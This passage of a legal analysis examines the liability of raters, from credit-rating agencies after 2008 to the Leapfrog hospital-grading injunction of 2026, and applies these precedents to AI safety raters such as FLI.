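The decision concerned only which damages a jury can award, and Powell wrote in his U.S. Supreme Court opinion that not all credit reports get reduced protection. Courts have to consider a report's content, form and context, and selling the report does not by itself determine how much protection it gets. FLI differs greatly from Dun & Bradstreet because it posts its grades online for everyone.

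Justice Byron White, who had joined the *Sullivan* decision in 1964, wanted to go further. He wrote in a separate opinion that the actual malice rule leaves the public with false information about public affairs and the victim with no remedy. His complaint also applies to public ratings, because a false grade misinforms the readers whom free-speech law is supposed to help.

### Triple-A grades for assets nobody could see

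The leading American cases after 2008 concern structured investment vehicles, or SIVs. An SIV sold short-term notes to investors and used the money to buy long-term assets that paid more interest, such as bundles of mortgages. When the notes fell due, it repaid them by selling new ones. Only 28 SIVs existed, and none survived the financial crisis.

CalPERS, California's public pension fund, put about $1.3 billion into triple-A notes from three SIVs, Cheyne, Sigma and Stanfield Victoria. It said it lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and perhaps more than $1 billion. CalPERS had relied directly on the ratings, because its investment rules allowed its outside managers to buy such notes only if they were rated highly enough. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and King County, Washington, also bought notes from Cheyne, and sued Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Morgan Stanley, the bank that had marketed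 the notes.

Ann Rutledge, who had held a senior ratings job at Moody's, gave evidence for CalPERS that the agencies had made a basic mistake. They foresaw a panic in which nobody would buy an SIV's new notes, but assumed that the SIV could then sell its assets for enough to repay the old ones. Such a panic would probably hurt asset sales too, especially if 28 SIVs were trying to sell hundreds of billions of dollars of similar assets at once. Rutledge said the agencies had "no empirical or logical basis" for their assumption.

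The agencies also had a financial stake in the result. According to CalPERS, they earned between $300,000 and $1 million for rating an SIV, compared with about $50,000 for a municipal bond of similar size, and often received the full fee only if the notes went on sale. PLANADVISER's *Judge Rejects Free Speech Shield for Credit Raters* reports that Judge Shira Scheindlin, who heard the New York case, said the agencies' fees for Cheyne were more than three times their normal rate and "contingent upon the receipt of desired ratings".

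In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co* (2009), Judge Scheindlin of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss the fraud claims against the rating agencies. She accepted that the First Amendment normally protects credit ratings unless the agency acted with actual malice. But she found that the Cheyne ratings did not get the same protection because they had gone to "a select group of investors rather than to the public at large", as quoted in The D&O Diary's *Rating Agencies' First Amendment Defense Rejected in Subprime Suit* (2009). She later also allowed a claim for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that somebody relied on. According to Steptoe's *Judge Scheindlin Allows Negligent Misrepresentation Claim Against Rating Agencies to Proceed*, she reasoned that the agencies had prepared the ratings to persuade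 this group of investors to buy.

The California Court of Appeal's *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc* (2014) deals with carelessness more fully. Moody's and S&P argued that a rating only predicts whether a borrower will pay. The judges disagreed for two reasons. The agencies knew far more about the structured investment vehicles (SIVs) they rated than any buyer did, since the SIVs kept their holdings secret and the agencies had helped design them. The agencies also kept checking each SIV after rating it, usually for a fee, so a triple-A rating was a claim about the SIV's present health as well as its future.

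A duty to every reader could bankrupt any rater, so the judges used a limit that California's highest court had set for auditors in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1992). Under *Bily*, a professional owes a duty only to people, or a defined group of people, whom it intends to influence in a particular kind of transaction. Being practically certain that they will rely on its work counts as intent, but knowing that strangers might rely on it is not enough. The SIV ratings met this test because federal law restricted the notes to certain large investors and the agencies expected their grades to appear in the sales documents.

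Disclaimers didn't protect the agencies at this stage. Moody's had told users of its website not to rely on any rating when making an investment decision. The judges said that such warnings don't tell buyers that a rating lacks a reasonable basis. They also quoted Moody's chief executive, who had testified to Congress that investors in these products lacked the information to form an independent view.

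Neither case reached a verdict. The California judges were deciding only whether to end the suit early under the state's anti-SLAPP law, so CalPERS only had to show that its claim had some merit. They left open whether it would later have to prove actual malice, because the agencies had also posted the ratings publicly. Moody's settled for $130 million in 2016, according to Fortune's *Moody's Pays $130 Million to Settle Financial Crisis Case* (2016). The New York case also settled. Robbins Geller Rudman & Dowd, the investors' law firm, quotes a Reuters comment contrasting it with more than three dozen suits in which investors had failed to overcome the free-speech defence. The decisions show that an American court may hear a carelessness claim against a rater in unusual circumstances, but neither court found that a rater had been careless.

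### Fraud in America, negligence in Australia

The Justice Department sued S&P for dishonesty in February 2013, under a law that allows civil penalties for fraud affecting federally insured banks. Banks and other investors had relied on S&P's grades for mortgage securities and for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which repackage other debts. The department alleged that S&P had inflated those grades to please the investment banks that sold the securities, while telling investors that its ratings were independent. S&P argued that its promises of independence were puffery, or vague self-praise. Judge David Carter rejected that argument later that year because S&P's written code set out what its analysts must and must not do.

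S&P settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion, half to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P* describes an agreed statement of facts in which S&P acknowledged that it had considered its relationships with clients when deciding whether to update its model for rating CDOs. S&P also acknowledged that relevant staff knew in 2007 that many of the mortgages behind its ratings were delinquent and that losses were probable, yet it kept issuing and confirming positive ratings. It agreed to withdraw its claim that the government was punishing it for downgrading American debt in 2011.

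The NZ Herald reported that S&P settled "without admitting wrongdoing", while the Justice Department stressed the facts S&P had admitted. Both can be right, since S&P accepted those facts without conceding that it broke the law. The settlement creates no duty of care, but it is good evidence that a rater's commercial interests can affect its grades even when it promises they won't.

Only the Australian litigation produced a judgment that a rating agency had been negligent. In late 2006, twelve local councils in New South Wales bought "Rembrandt notes", complex securities arranged by the bank ABN Amro. S&P had rated the notes triple-A, and the councils would not have bought them otherwise. In less than two years, the councils lost more than 90% of the A$17 million they invested. S&P had assumed that the notes were much less volatile than they were, and ABN Amro had given it misleading information.

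Justice Jayne Jagot ruled for the councils in 2012, and three appeal judges unanimously upheld her decision in *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014). The Federal Court of Australia believes hers was the first judgment anywhere against a rating agency for negligence or misleading conduct.

By the time of the appeal, S&P accepted that its rating was flawed but denied owing the councils a duty. According to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014), the judges found that S&P knew investors in these notes would rely on its work, and that none of the councils could have repeated the analysis. S&P could owe the councils a duty without knowing their names, because investors in one set of notes are an identifiable group. The duty covered only the notes' creditworthiness. S&P, ABN Amro and the firm that sold the notes to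 the councils each had to pay a third of the losses.

The judges also held that the rating was misleading. The triple-A grade meant that S&P thought the notes' capacity to pay was "extremely strong" and had reasonable grounds for thinking so, and neither was true. In *Compuware*, by contrast, the Sixth Circuit treated a credit rating as a prediction that nobody could prove false. The Australian court took the rating to include a statement about the work behind it, and evidence can show whether the rater did that work. The decision would be less useful to a buyer who could have done the analysis alone. CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* suggests that sophisticated investors, or buyers of simpler products, would find it much harder to establish a duty.

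### New statutes in America and Europe

Congress tried to make rating agencies easier to sue in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. An investor who sues for securities fraud must normally allege facts that strongly suggest the defendant acted dishonestly or recklessly. Under section 933, it is enough to allege facts strongly suggesting that an agency knowingly or recklessly failed to do one of two things:

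- reasonably investigate the facts on which its own rating method relied
- obtain reasonable verification of those facts from competent sources independent of the issuer and the bank selling the security

The agency may check a sample instead of doing a full audit. Section 933 also subjects agencies' statements to the same enforcement rules as those of accountants and securities analysts, and denies them the special protection that securities law gives to forecasts.

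The reference to the agency's own method is clever because a court can decide whether the agency checked its facts without having to choose a better method. Regulators can't make that choice either, because in 2006 Congress barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the states from regulating the substance of ratings. Moody's and S&P argued that the 2006 law also blocked CalPERS's suit, but the California Court of Appeal disagreed. Section 933 still requires at least recklessness, so Congress did not impose an ordinary duty of care.

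Section 939G went further by cancelling an SEC rule that had exempted the major rating agencies from liability as experts. When an expert agrees to let a company quote its work in the disclosure documents for a public offering, investors can sue the expert if that work is materially false. The expert's main defence is to show that it investigated reasonably and believed what it wrote.

The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required issuers of many asset-backed securities, such as bonds backed by car loans, to disclose those ratings. Issuers could not meet this requirement without the agencies' consent, and public sales of these bonds stalled. Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, asked the SEC for help. On 22 July 2010, the day after the president signed the act, SEC staff wrote that they would not recommend enforcement action if Ford Credit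 left the ratings out. The letter was due to expire after six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely.

Investors could still get the ratings elsewhere, so the agencies kept their business and avoided the new liability. Congress had made liability depend on the agencies' consent when the market could not function without their ratings. An AI auditor could likewise avoid liability by refusing to let a developer quote its report to investors, unless the law required both the audit and its publication.

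In 2013 the European Union made credit rating agencies liable for some careless ratings by adding Article 35a to its regulation on them. An investor or issuer can claim damages if an agency broke one of the rules listed in the regulation, intentionally or through gross negligence, and the breach affected a rating. The listed rules include ones on conflicts of interest and the quality of rating methods. An investor must also have reasonably relied on the rating. An issuer can't claim if its own misleading information caused the breach.

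Ordinary carelessness is not enough for a claim under Article 35a, although claimants can still bring other claims that national law allows. The meaning of "gross negligence" also depends on national law, and British regulations define it as recklessness by the agency's senior managers. Claimants must provide detailed evidence of the breach, though courts must consider that the agency may hold much of it. The threshold protects agencies from suits over small mistakes, but it would also have protected Dun & Bradstreet if a court had seen the student's error as ordinary carelessness.

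### Misled users and harshly graded companies

CalPERS relied on a rating that was too generous, while Greenmoss was harmed by a report that was too harsh. American law gives each kind of claimant a different way to sue.

| | User misled by a generous grade | Company hurt by a harsh grade |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the loss | The user relied on the grade | Other people relied on the grade and avoided the company |
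| Usual claim | Negligent misrepresentation | Defamation |
| Main difficulty | Showing that the rater aimed the grade at a defined group making a particular kind of decision | Proving a false statement of fact and, for a public figure, actual malice |
| Examples | CalPERS, the Australian councils | Greenmoss, Compuware |

A court that lets investors sue over a careless rating that praises a company has not necessarily decided that the company can sue over a careless rating that criticises it. The investors needed the rater to be careful on their behalf, because a careless rating was no use to them. A company that never asked for a rating has no such relationship with the rater. If it could sue for negligence, it could also get round the protections that defamation law gives people who criticise public figures.

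New Zealand's Court of Appeal used this reasoning in *Bell-Booth Group v Attorney-General* (1989). The agriculture ministry had tested a liquid seaweed fertiliser and announced on television that it did not work. The seller sued in negligence and lost, because the judges thought defamation law already struck the right balance between reputation and free speech. Britain's House of Lords, by contrast, held in *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1995) that an employer can owe a former employee a duty to take care when writing a reference. But an employer knows the employee, usually holds the relevant records, and writes the reference partly for the employee's benefit, whereas FLI has no comparable relationship with DeepSeek.

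Article 35a lets investors and issuers sue the same agency under the same threshold. A careless grade can hurt either group, so equal treatment seems fair, but a rater will grade low if it fears suits from misled users and high if it fears suits from angry companies. Economists have tested whether Dodd-Frank made credit ratings more accurate or merely lower. In AI, a rater would probably feel more pressure to grade high, because a few rich developers can afford to sue while most people who read safety ratings would struggle to prove any loss.

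### Which AI raters would owe a duty of care

The leading cases are all more than ten years old, and no decision from 2025 or 2026 seems to have changed the rules they set. Those rules would treat an unpaid public rater of AI developers very differently from an auditor hired by a developer.

Suppose an investor bought shares in Anthropic because it had the best grade in FLI's index, and the shares then fell after a safety failure that FLI should have noticed. FLI would have a good defence under *Bily*. It did not prepare the grade for a share sale and can't know which readers will use it to buy shares. It works mainly from public information, so a serious investor could check much of the evidence. FLI gives its grades away, so it would have no income from them to cover a loss that could run to billions of dollars.

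Suppose OpenAI paid a firm to audit its safety testing and gave the report to investors in a funding round. The auditor would see unreleased models and internal records that the investors could not. It would also know who would read the report and what decision they faced. If it wrote that OpenAI had tested for every dangerous capability on an agreed list, when nobody had checked half of them, the investors would have a claim much like CalPERS's. The auditor would look worse if its fee depended on a favourable report or if it had designed the testing programme it audited. It could at least include the risk of such a claim in its price and buy insurance against it.

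A duty of care is easiest to justify for the auditor's factual checks, such as whether anyone ran the tests. When the auditor judges that a model is safe enough to release, the duty should require little more than using a method that has some support. Rutledge said the SIV ratings lacked such a method.

Raters may be easier to hold liable for physical injuries than for investors' purely financial losses. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*. The magazine had allowed the seller to advertise the shoes with its seal of approval, and she alleged that it had not tested them properly. An AI rater that licensed a safety badge for developers' products would run a similar risk, even if it published its grades for free.

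Some raters could both publish ratings and sell private assessments. Suppose SaferAI, which publishes ratings, also sold a confidential assessment of Mistral to five insurers. If the assessment was carelessly generous, the insurers could argue that SaferAI had written it to guide their decision to offer cover. If it contained a false and damaging claim, Mistral could cite *Greenmoss* and argue that a private report to five customers deserves less protection than the public ratings. SaferAI could answer that AI safety is a matter of public concern even if few people read the report, and *Greenmoss* does not rule out that argument.

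## The case that a misleading grade is a deceptive practice

A rated company can sometimes avoid the hardest parts of defamation and negligence by suing under consumer-protection law. It has to show that the grade was likely to mislead ordinary readers and harm them, but not that the grade is false, that the rater doubted it or that the rater owed anyone a duty of care. The case for allowing such suits rests on how people use grades. A patient who sees that a hospital got an F will probably look for another hospital without reading the scoring rules. If the hospital got the F largely because it didn't fill in a questionnaire, the grade has misled her, even if the rater followed its rules exactly.

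In *Good Samaritan Medical Center v. The Leapfrog Group*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) ruled in March that the grades Leapfrog, a nonprofit, gave five Florida hospitals were unfair and deceptive, and ordered it to withdraw them. Leapfrog has appealed. Of the raters that have lost in court, Leapfrog is probably the most similar to an AI safety rater, because it grades safety, hospitals don't ask for its grades, and it relies partly on a voluntary survey.

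### How Leapfrog scored hospitals that skipped its survey

Leapfrog gives American hospitals a letter grade from A to F every spring and fall, based on 22 measures from its survey and from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Ten measures cover what happened to patients, such as infections and falls, and the other twelve mostly cover whether a hospital has safe practices in place. Each group makes up half the grade.

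Seven of the twelve practice measures come only from the survey. When a hospital skips the survey, Leapfrog drops three of them and fills in the other four:

- ordering drugs by computer
- scanning bar codes before giving a drug
- having specialist doctors in intensive care
- hand hygiene

Before fall 2024, when a hospital didn't answer Leapfrog's survey, Leapfrog used the hospital's own recent score if there was one. Otherwise it assigned the average score of similar hospitals, except on intensive care, where it already assigned a low score. Leapfrog came to think this rewarded hospitals for not answering, since one with poor hand hygiene could get an average score that way. Judge Donald Middlebrooks, who decided the case, called the problem "understandable".

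The new rule replaced the average with the lowest score that any participating hospital had received on each measure. Those scores were 15 out of 100 for computer ordering, 25 for bar codes, 5 for intensive care and 15 for hand hygiene, a total of 60 out of 400. The average participant scored 362 in spring 2025. No participant had the lowest score on all four measures, so the rule gave hospitals that did not participate a lower total than any hospital Leapfrog had measured.

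The four measures also counted for more when a hospital did not respond, because Leapfrog spread the weight of the three dropped measures over the remaining measures in the practice half of the grade.

| Practice measures | Weight for a participant | Weight for a non-participant |
|---|---|---|
| Five from Medicare | 15% | 19% |
| Four that Leapfrog fills in | 24% | 31% |
| Three that Leapfrog drops | 11% | 0% |
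| Total | 50% | 50% |

The combined weight of the remaining measures rose from 39 points to 50, so the share of the four rose to about 31% (24 × 50 / 39).

### Would the hospitals have had bad grades anyway?

The five hospitals, owned by the for-profit chain Tenet Healthcare, stopped answering the survey during the Covid-19 pandemic. Their last answers, in 2021, earned them 370 of the 400 points. Between spring and fall 2024, Palm Beach Gardens fell from a C to an F, Delray from a D to an F, and St. Mary's from a C to a D. The ruling lists both Good Samaritan and West Boca with a D for that fall in one place and an F in another.

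The hospitals sued in April 2025 and later dropped their claim for damages, leaving only a request for an injunction. Middlebrooks refused to dismiss the case that July, as Bloomberg Law's *Hospital Grading Group Fails to Shake Deceptive Practices Suit* (2025) reported. In January 2026 he refused to decide it without a trial because the sides disagreed about basic facts, including whether filling in missing scores was a reliable method. He heard the evidence over five days without a jury.

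Each side's expert recalculated the grades. Mark Rule, for Leapfrog, treated the four scores as missing and spread their weight over the data Leapfrog had, and the hospitals' poor grades stayed the same. Sean Nicholson, a health economist testifying for the hospitals, gave them the average score on all seven survey-only practice measures and reached a different conclusion. Middlebrooks wrote that neither calculation settled whether the assigned scores had made a meaningful difference.

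He had a good technical objection to Rule's version. Leapfrog doesn't grade a hospital that lacks more than six measures, and these hospitals would have lacked seven. By filling in four of them, Leapfrog could publish a grade that its own rules would otherwise have barred. Nicholson's version also has a problem, because it assumes that hospitals that don't answer are as good as those that do, which Leapfrog disputed.

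In a defamation case, this uncertainty could have defeated the hospitals' claim, because they would have had to prove that Leapfrog made a false statement and link their losses to it. Middlebrooks thought the uncertainty was mostly irrelevant under the consumer-protection statute. Even if the hospitals performed poorly, Leapfrog had told patients that it had measured things it had not.

### What patients saw

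Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act covers a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. Middlebrooks compared Leapfrog's website with its conduct. The site described the method as "peer-reviewed", but nobody had peer-reviewed it. It also said the grade reflected safety, not whether a hospital completed the survey.

The graphics had a similar effect. Leapfrog showed each measure as a gauge and marked some gauges with a question mark and the words "Declined to Report", so a low reading without the question mark looked like a real result. Middlebrooks thought the odd-looking scores made this worse, because readers would take a 15 for an actual measurement. He added that even a zero would mislead them.

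Leapfrog argued, correctly, that it had disclosed the rule in a footnote and in its scoring document. The hospitals' marketing expert testified that it took 23 clicks to reach the footnote. About 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the scoring document, which explains the rule on page 16. Middlebrooks accepted that this figure can't show that the other 97% believed anything false, but it does show that few visitors saw the document's explanation.

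Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, testified that the document wasn't meant for the average lay person. Two days after the ruling, she called every element of the method "accessible to a lay audience" in *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* (Binder, 2026).

In defamation cases, American courts usually read a grade together with its explanation. Middlebrooks instead asked what a hurried patient would conclude from the grade alone, and wrote that in many cases the deception "may be complete as soon as the grade is viewed". If other courts agree, publishing the evidence behind a rating will protect a rater much less under consumer-protection law than under defamation law.

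### A penalty for not answering

Middlebrooks also found the grades unfair, which is a separate way to violate the Florida statute. He applied two tests. Under the newer one, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Under the older one, it is unfair if it offends public policy and is, for example, oppressive or unscrupulous. He found the grades unfair under both, mainly because of Leapfrog's reason for changing the rule.

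The evidence of Leapfrog's motive came from its own people. Binder had written that assigning the lowest score would be "a major incentive to report to the survey". Patrick Romano, a doctor on its expert panel, called the plan a "backdoor approach to penalizing nonparticipation" and advised Leapfrog that if it meant to penalise hospitals, it should do so openly. The panel never voted on the change. Participation rose from 73% to 79% afterwards, and Middlebrooks concluded that the pressure had worked. But participation had been only 64% in 2023, so it was probably already rising for other reasons.

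Leapfrog's financial interests strengthened the inference. According to one internal document, higher participation would make Leapfrog's data more valuable to license, and in 2022 customers signed contracts worth between $7,500 and $252,607. *Leapfrog Group's legal defeat underscores challenges of rating hospital quality* (Bannow, 2026) reports that most of Leapfrog's income comes from hospitals that pay to use logos and other materials promoting their grades. Leapfrog had also used a grant from Google to show the failing grades to people who searched for the five hospitals.

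In the Colorado school district's suit against Moody's, the court treated the rating as opinion regardless of the alleged bad motive. Middlebrooks, however, wrote that intent matters in deciding whether a practice is deceptive or unfair. Deception claims of this kind don't usually require intent, so a rater with honest motives could still lose because of statements on its website. A rater whose emails suggest a bad motive is in more danger under this statute than under defamation law.

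The evidence of harm was vivid but less conclusive. A man with an open fracture of the finger left West Boca against medical advice after his daughter looked up the hospital's grade. Walk-in emergency visits there fell by about 15% in a year, while ambulance arrivals, where patients don't choose the hospital, fell by only 3%. The comparison is sensible, but it measures the effect of a bad grade rather than the effect of the rule change, because West Boca already had a D before the rule changed. Most of this evidence came from the hospitals' chief executives. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida could accept it partly because an injunction requires only likely injury to consumers.

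### What the injunction requires

Middlebrooks gave the hospitals nearly everything they asked for. His order has five parts.

1. Leapfrog must not grade the five hospitals by any method that fills in values for data they didn't supply, scores or weighs non-participants differently, or otherwise lowers a grade because a hospital supplied no data.
2. It had five business days from judgment to withdraw their grades for fall 2024, spring 2025 and fall 2025, and to stop promoting them.
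3. It had 30 days to tell everyone who had paid to license those grades that the court had found them deceptive and unfair.
4. It must put the same notice in contracts and advertising for licences in five local postal areas during the next grading cycle. The hospitals wanted this for six cycles, which Middlebrooks thought excessive.
5. It must not try to get round the order.

The first part of the order also forbids Rule's method of leaving out the missing measures and spreading their weight over the others, because that would weigh non-participants differently. To grade the five hospitals at all, Leapfrog would have to use only measures that it has for every hospital, which in practice means giving up much of its survey.

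The order also applies regardless of what Leapfrog tells readers. If Leapfrog printed "F: this hospital did not answer our survey" in large type, nobody would mistake the grade for a measurement of hand hygiene, but the order would still ban it. Only the finding of unfairness can support banning a grade with that explanation. Middlebrooks reasoned that Leapfrog had no right to the hospitals' private data and so no right to punish them for withholding it.

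### The free-speech question

The opinion defence plays no part in Middlebrooks's reasoning on deception, unfairness or the remedy. He treats grading as a business practice and asks how it affects consumers. When he weighs the injunction, he considers harm to the hospitals, Leapfrog and the public, but does not discuss the First Amendment, even though the order restricts what Leapfrog may publish.

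On 10 September 2026, Leapfrog filed a brief centred on free speech with the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. WUSF's *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades* (2026) reports three main arguments. Leapfrog says its grades are opinions about hospital safety, not "irrefutable, objective scientific fact". It says the hospitals are using a consumer-protection law to silence a critic. And it says that even if the grades count as factual statements, Tenet never proved malice.

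The first argument is strong for the letter grades. Leapfrog chose the measures, the weights and the assigned scores, much as Avvo chose its formula for rating lawyers. The argument is weaker for the website's claims about the grades, because a court can check whether anyone peer-reviewed a method. Connecticut's highest court dismissed Gartner's claims of objectivity as puffery, but "peer-reviewed" is more specific than "objective". On malice, Leapfrog could point out that a journal published its panel's approach in 2013 and that whoever wrote the website may have had that article in mind. But the article promised "no penalties for missing data", so Leapfrog could hardly have thought that it covered the new rule.

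The hospitals would naturally reply that the grades are commercial speech. In *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect commercial speech that misleads. *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) lists three signs of commercial speech: it takes the form of an advertisement, refers to a product and has an economic motive. No single sign is decisive. Leapfrog sold licences and placed advertisements, but it gives the grades away and doesn't sell hospital care. A grade that warns patients away from a hospital is not much like an offer to sell them something.

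The Ninth Circuit has let a similar claim go forward. In *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021), a maker of vitamin supplements alleged that a supposedly independent buyer's guide secretly took money from a rival to rank that rival first. Two of the three judges held that the guide could count as commercial speech if this was true. But they treated its star ratings as opinion and allowed the claim mainly over its statements about its independence. Nobody has shown that Leapfrog sold grades, so it has a better case for full First Amendment protection than NutriSearch did.

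Leapfrog's best precedent on the injunction may be *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971). A Chicago community group had handed out leaflets attacking an estate agent in his home suburb, to pressure him into signing an agreement. An Illinois court banned the leaflets as coercive. The Supreme Court lifted the ban and held that speech doesn't lose its protection merely because the speaker wants to coerce someone. If Leapfrog's grades are fully protected speech, a court can't stop it from publishing them because it wants to pressure hospitals into answering its survey. *Keefe* helps Leapfrog much less if the grades are misleading commercial speech.

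Either way, the Eleventh Circuit might leave a narrower order in place. It could uphold the finding that the website misled patients and require Leapfrog to correct the site, but still let Leapfrog count a hospital's silence against it if the site plainly says so.

### Leapfrog's supporters and critics

Binder called the ruling "a threat to patient safety" in her statement. She said the trial focused on one detail that probably didn't change the grades, and ignored evidence from Leapfrog and Medicare that the hospitals were harming patients. She warned that businesses in Florida could now sue any rater whose rating hurt them, from Amazon to Yelp. That warning goes too far, because the ruling relies heavily on specific things Leapfrog said and wrote. But any rater that scores companies on incomplete data has some reason to worry.

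The Leapfrog Group also says that skipping the survey doesn't automatically lower a grade, since more than 400 hospitals that skipped it in spring 2025 got better grades than the five hospitals. That weakens Middlebrooks's remark that a passing grade was "almost impossible" for non-participants, but those 400 might have got even higher grades without the rule. In the same season, 902 participants got an A, compared with two non-participants subject to the rule, and no participant got an F.

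Barak Richman, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bannow that the statute is meant to protect consumers, not the businesses being evaluated. He doubts that the ruling will stand, and joked that his law school could now sue *U.S. News & World Report* over its ranking. But a Florida appeals court has read the statute more broadly, holding in *Caribbean Cruise Line v. Better Business Bureau of Palm Beach County* (2015) that a business can sue without being a consumer if it shows that consumers were harmed. Middlebrooks cited that decision in the January order attached to the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026).

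News organisations have backed Leapfrog on First Amendment grounds, according to Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute*. People who work on hospital safety are more divided. Carol McLay, a past president of a professional association for infection control, told Bannow that Leapfrog seemed to be pressing hospitals to take a survey it profits from. Michael Ramsay of the Patient Safety Movement Foundation had little sympathy for hospitals' complaint about the workload, because he thinks a hospital should know its own safety data.

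### Is silence evidence of poor safety?

Leapfrog defended the low scores partly by arguing that hospitals with bad results are less likely to report them. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a formal version of this argument in 1981. Suppose every seller knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. The best seller will disclose, so buyers will think less of those who stay silent. The best of the remaining sellers then has a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the worst seller stays silent, so buyers are right to assume that a silent seller has the lowest quality.

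The argument fails when disclosure is burdensome, because a good seller may also decide not to bother. Binder estimated that the survey takes two weeks of staff time. Middlebrooks thought this burden adequately explained the hospitals' silence, and he noted that Leapfrog had done no analysis showing that silent hospitals performed worse on these measures. Leapfrog's earlier use of the average probably scored these hospitals too high, and its use of the minimum almost certainly scored them too low. Leapfrog could have tested this by checking the first-year scores of hospitals that had recently joined the survey.

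Other raters have also penalised organisations for not supplying data. Reed College in Oregon stopped sending data to *U.S. News* in 1995. Colin Diver, who later became its president, wrote that the magazine gave Reed the lowest possible values for the missing data, and that the college fell from the second quartile of the ranking to the bottom quartile in a single year. CDP, a nonprofit that scores companies on environmental disclosure, gives an F to those that don't answer its questionnaire, but it states that the F doesn't mean poor environmental performance. CDP's approach is more honest, though many people will see the F without the explanation.

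### The cost of losing

On 15 May 2026 the hospitals asked Middlebrooks to make Leapfrog pay $10,499,880.47 in legal fees and costs, about $2 million for each hospital. Florida's statute lets a judge award fees to the winner, even if it has dropped its claim for damages. *Tenet system asks court to make Leapfrog pay $10.5M in legal fees* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the hospitals blamed Leapfrog for running up the bill, partly by handing over nearly a million documents without checking which were relevant. Leapfrog called the request an attempt to impose "a financial death sentence" and said the hospitals had used more than two dozen lawyers against its handful.

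In June Middlebrooks refused to reconsider his ruling and postponed a decision on fees until Leapfrog has used up its appeals (WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026)). The hospitals can then ask for fees again.

The order covers five hospitals, but in spring 2026 Leapfrog withheld grades from about 450 because they hadn't answered its survey. Some had presumably been doing well, given how many non-participants had scored higher than the Tenet hospitals a year earlier. Patients lost those grades along with the misleading ones, and a hospital that expects a bad grade can now avoid it by not answering. Middlebrooks's ruling doesn't discuss these effects, perhaps because Leapfrog chose to go further than he required.

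Leapfrog now faces a legal challenge from a state government as well as a hospital chain. In November 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued both Leapfrog and its chief executive, Binder, in Seminole County (Gay (2026), in *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*). He alleges that Leapfrog misled consumers by giving hospitals that declined its survey the lowest possible scores without data to support them. He also disputes its claim that the ratings were peer-reviewed and backed by experts (Mayer (2026), in *Florida AG sues Leapfrog*).

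Uthmeier has used consumer-protection law against expert bodies before. In December 2025, he invoked the statute from the Leapfrog case against three medical associations over their guidelines on gender-affirming care for minors, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Florida Sues Medical Associations Over Trans Care Advocacy* (2025). Those groups publish guidelines rather than grades, but the suit shows that an attorney general can use this kind of law in a political dispute over expert judgment, and AI safety could easily become the subject of another such dispute.

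### Would the same argument work against FLI?

FLI also penalizes companies that ignore its survey, but the penalty is much smaller than Leapfrog's, and FLI is more open about it.

| | Leapfrog, from fall 2024 | FLI, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a silent party loses | Most of the points on four measures | Credit on one of 37 indicators, and a chance to fill gaps in the evidence |
| Direct share of the grade | 31% | About 1.7%, if reviewers weigh the indicators in a domain equally |
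| What the rater tells readers | The website said that grades did not depend on completing the survey | FLI lists the survey as an indicator, names the companies that replied and publishes their answers |
| What silence is supposed to measure | Practices such as hand hygiene | Willingness to share information |
| Income from ratings | Licences for logos and data | Apparently none, since FLI gives its grades away |

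The 1.7% comes from dividing one domain's sixth of the score among ten indicators, and it is worth at most 4.3 / 60, or about 0.07 points. Even that could matter, since xAI ignored the survey and was 0.05 points short of a passing grade. A reply might have saved xAI from an F, but nobody can say that it would have, because FLI's reviewers don't add up indicators this way.

The indirect effect may be larger. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, and they have the four lowest scores in the index. Companies with weak safety programmes may avoid questions about them, or reviewers may have marked these four down for missing answers. Answering takes a large developer little effort, so silence is probably stronger evidence about these companies than it was about the hospitals, although a company may also fear giving information to rivals or to people who might sue it.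 If a court barred FLI from holding missing answers against companies, and FLI reacted as Leapfrog did, the index would lose its four lowest-scoring companies.

Three differences would help FLI in court. Its lack of sales makes its grades harder to treat as commercial speech, which matters most if the Eleventh Circuit decides the appeal on First Amendment grounds. Its openness about the survey makes that indicator hard to call deceptive. And an AI company would struggle to show that a grade had injured consumers, since choosing a different chatbot because of an F doesn't harm someone the way putting off surgery could.

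FLI's nonprofit status would help it less than it might expect. Florida's statute expressly covers nonprofit activity, and Leapfrog is also a nonprofit. FLI's stated aim of creating reputational pressure could also look bad to a judge who saw Leapfrog's pressure as bullying, though pushing a company to be safer is easier to defend than pushing it to fill in a form.

FLI would be most exposed to a deceptive-practice claim over grades like Z.ai's F for governance, which rested largely on missing evidence. A company could use Middlebrooks's reasoning to argue that the F misleads readers before they reach FLI's explanation. It could make the same argument about SaferAI's 0% scores.

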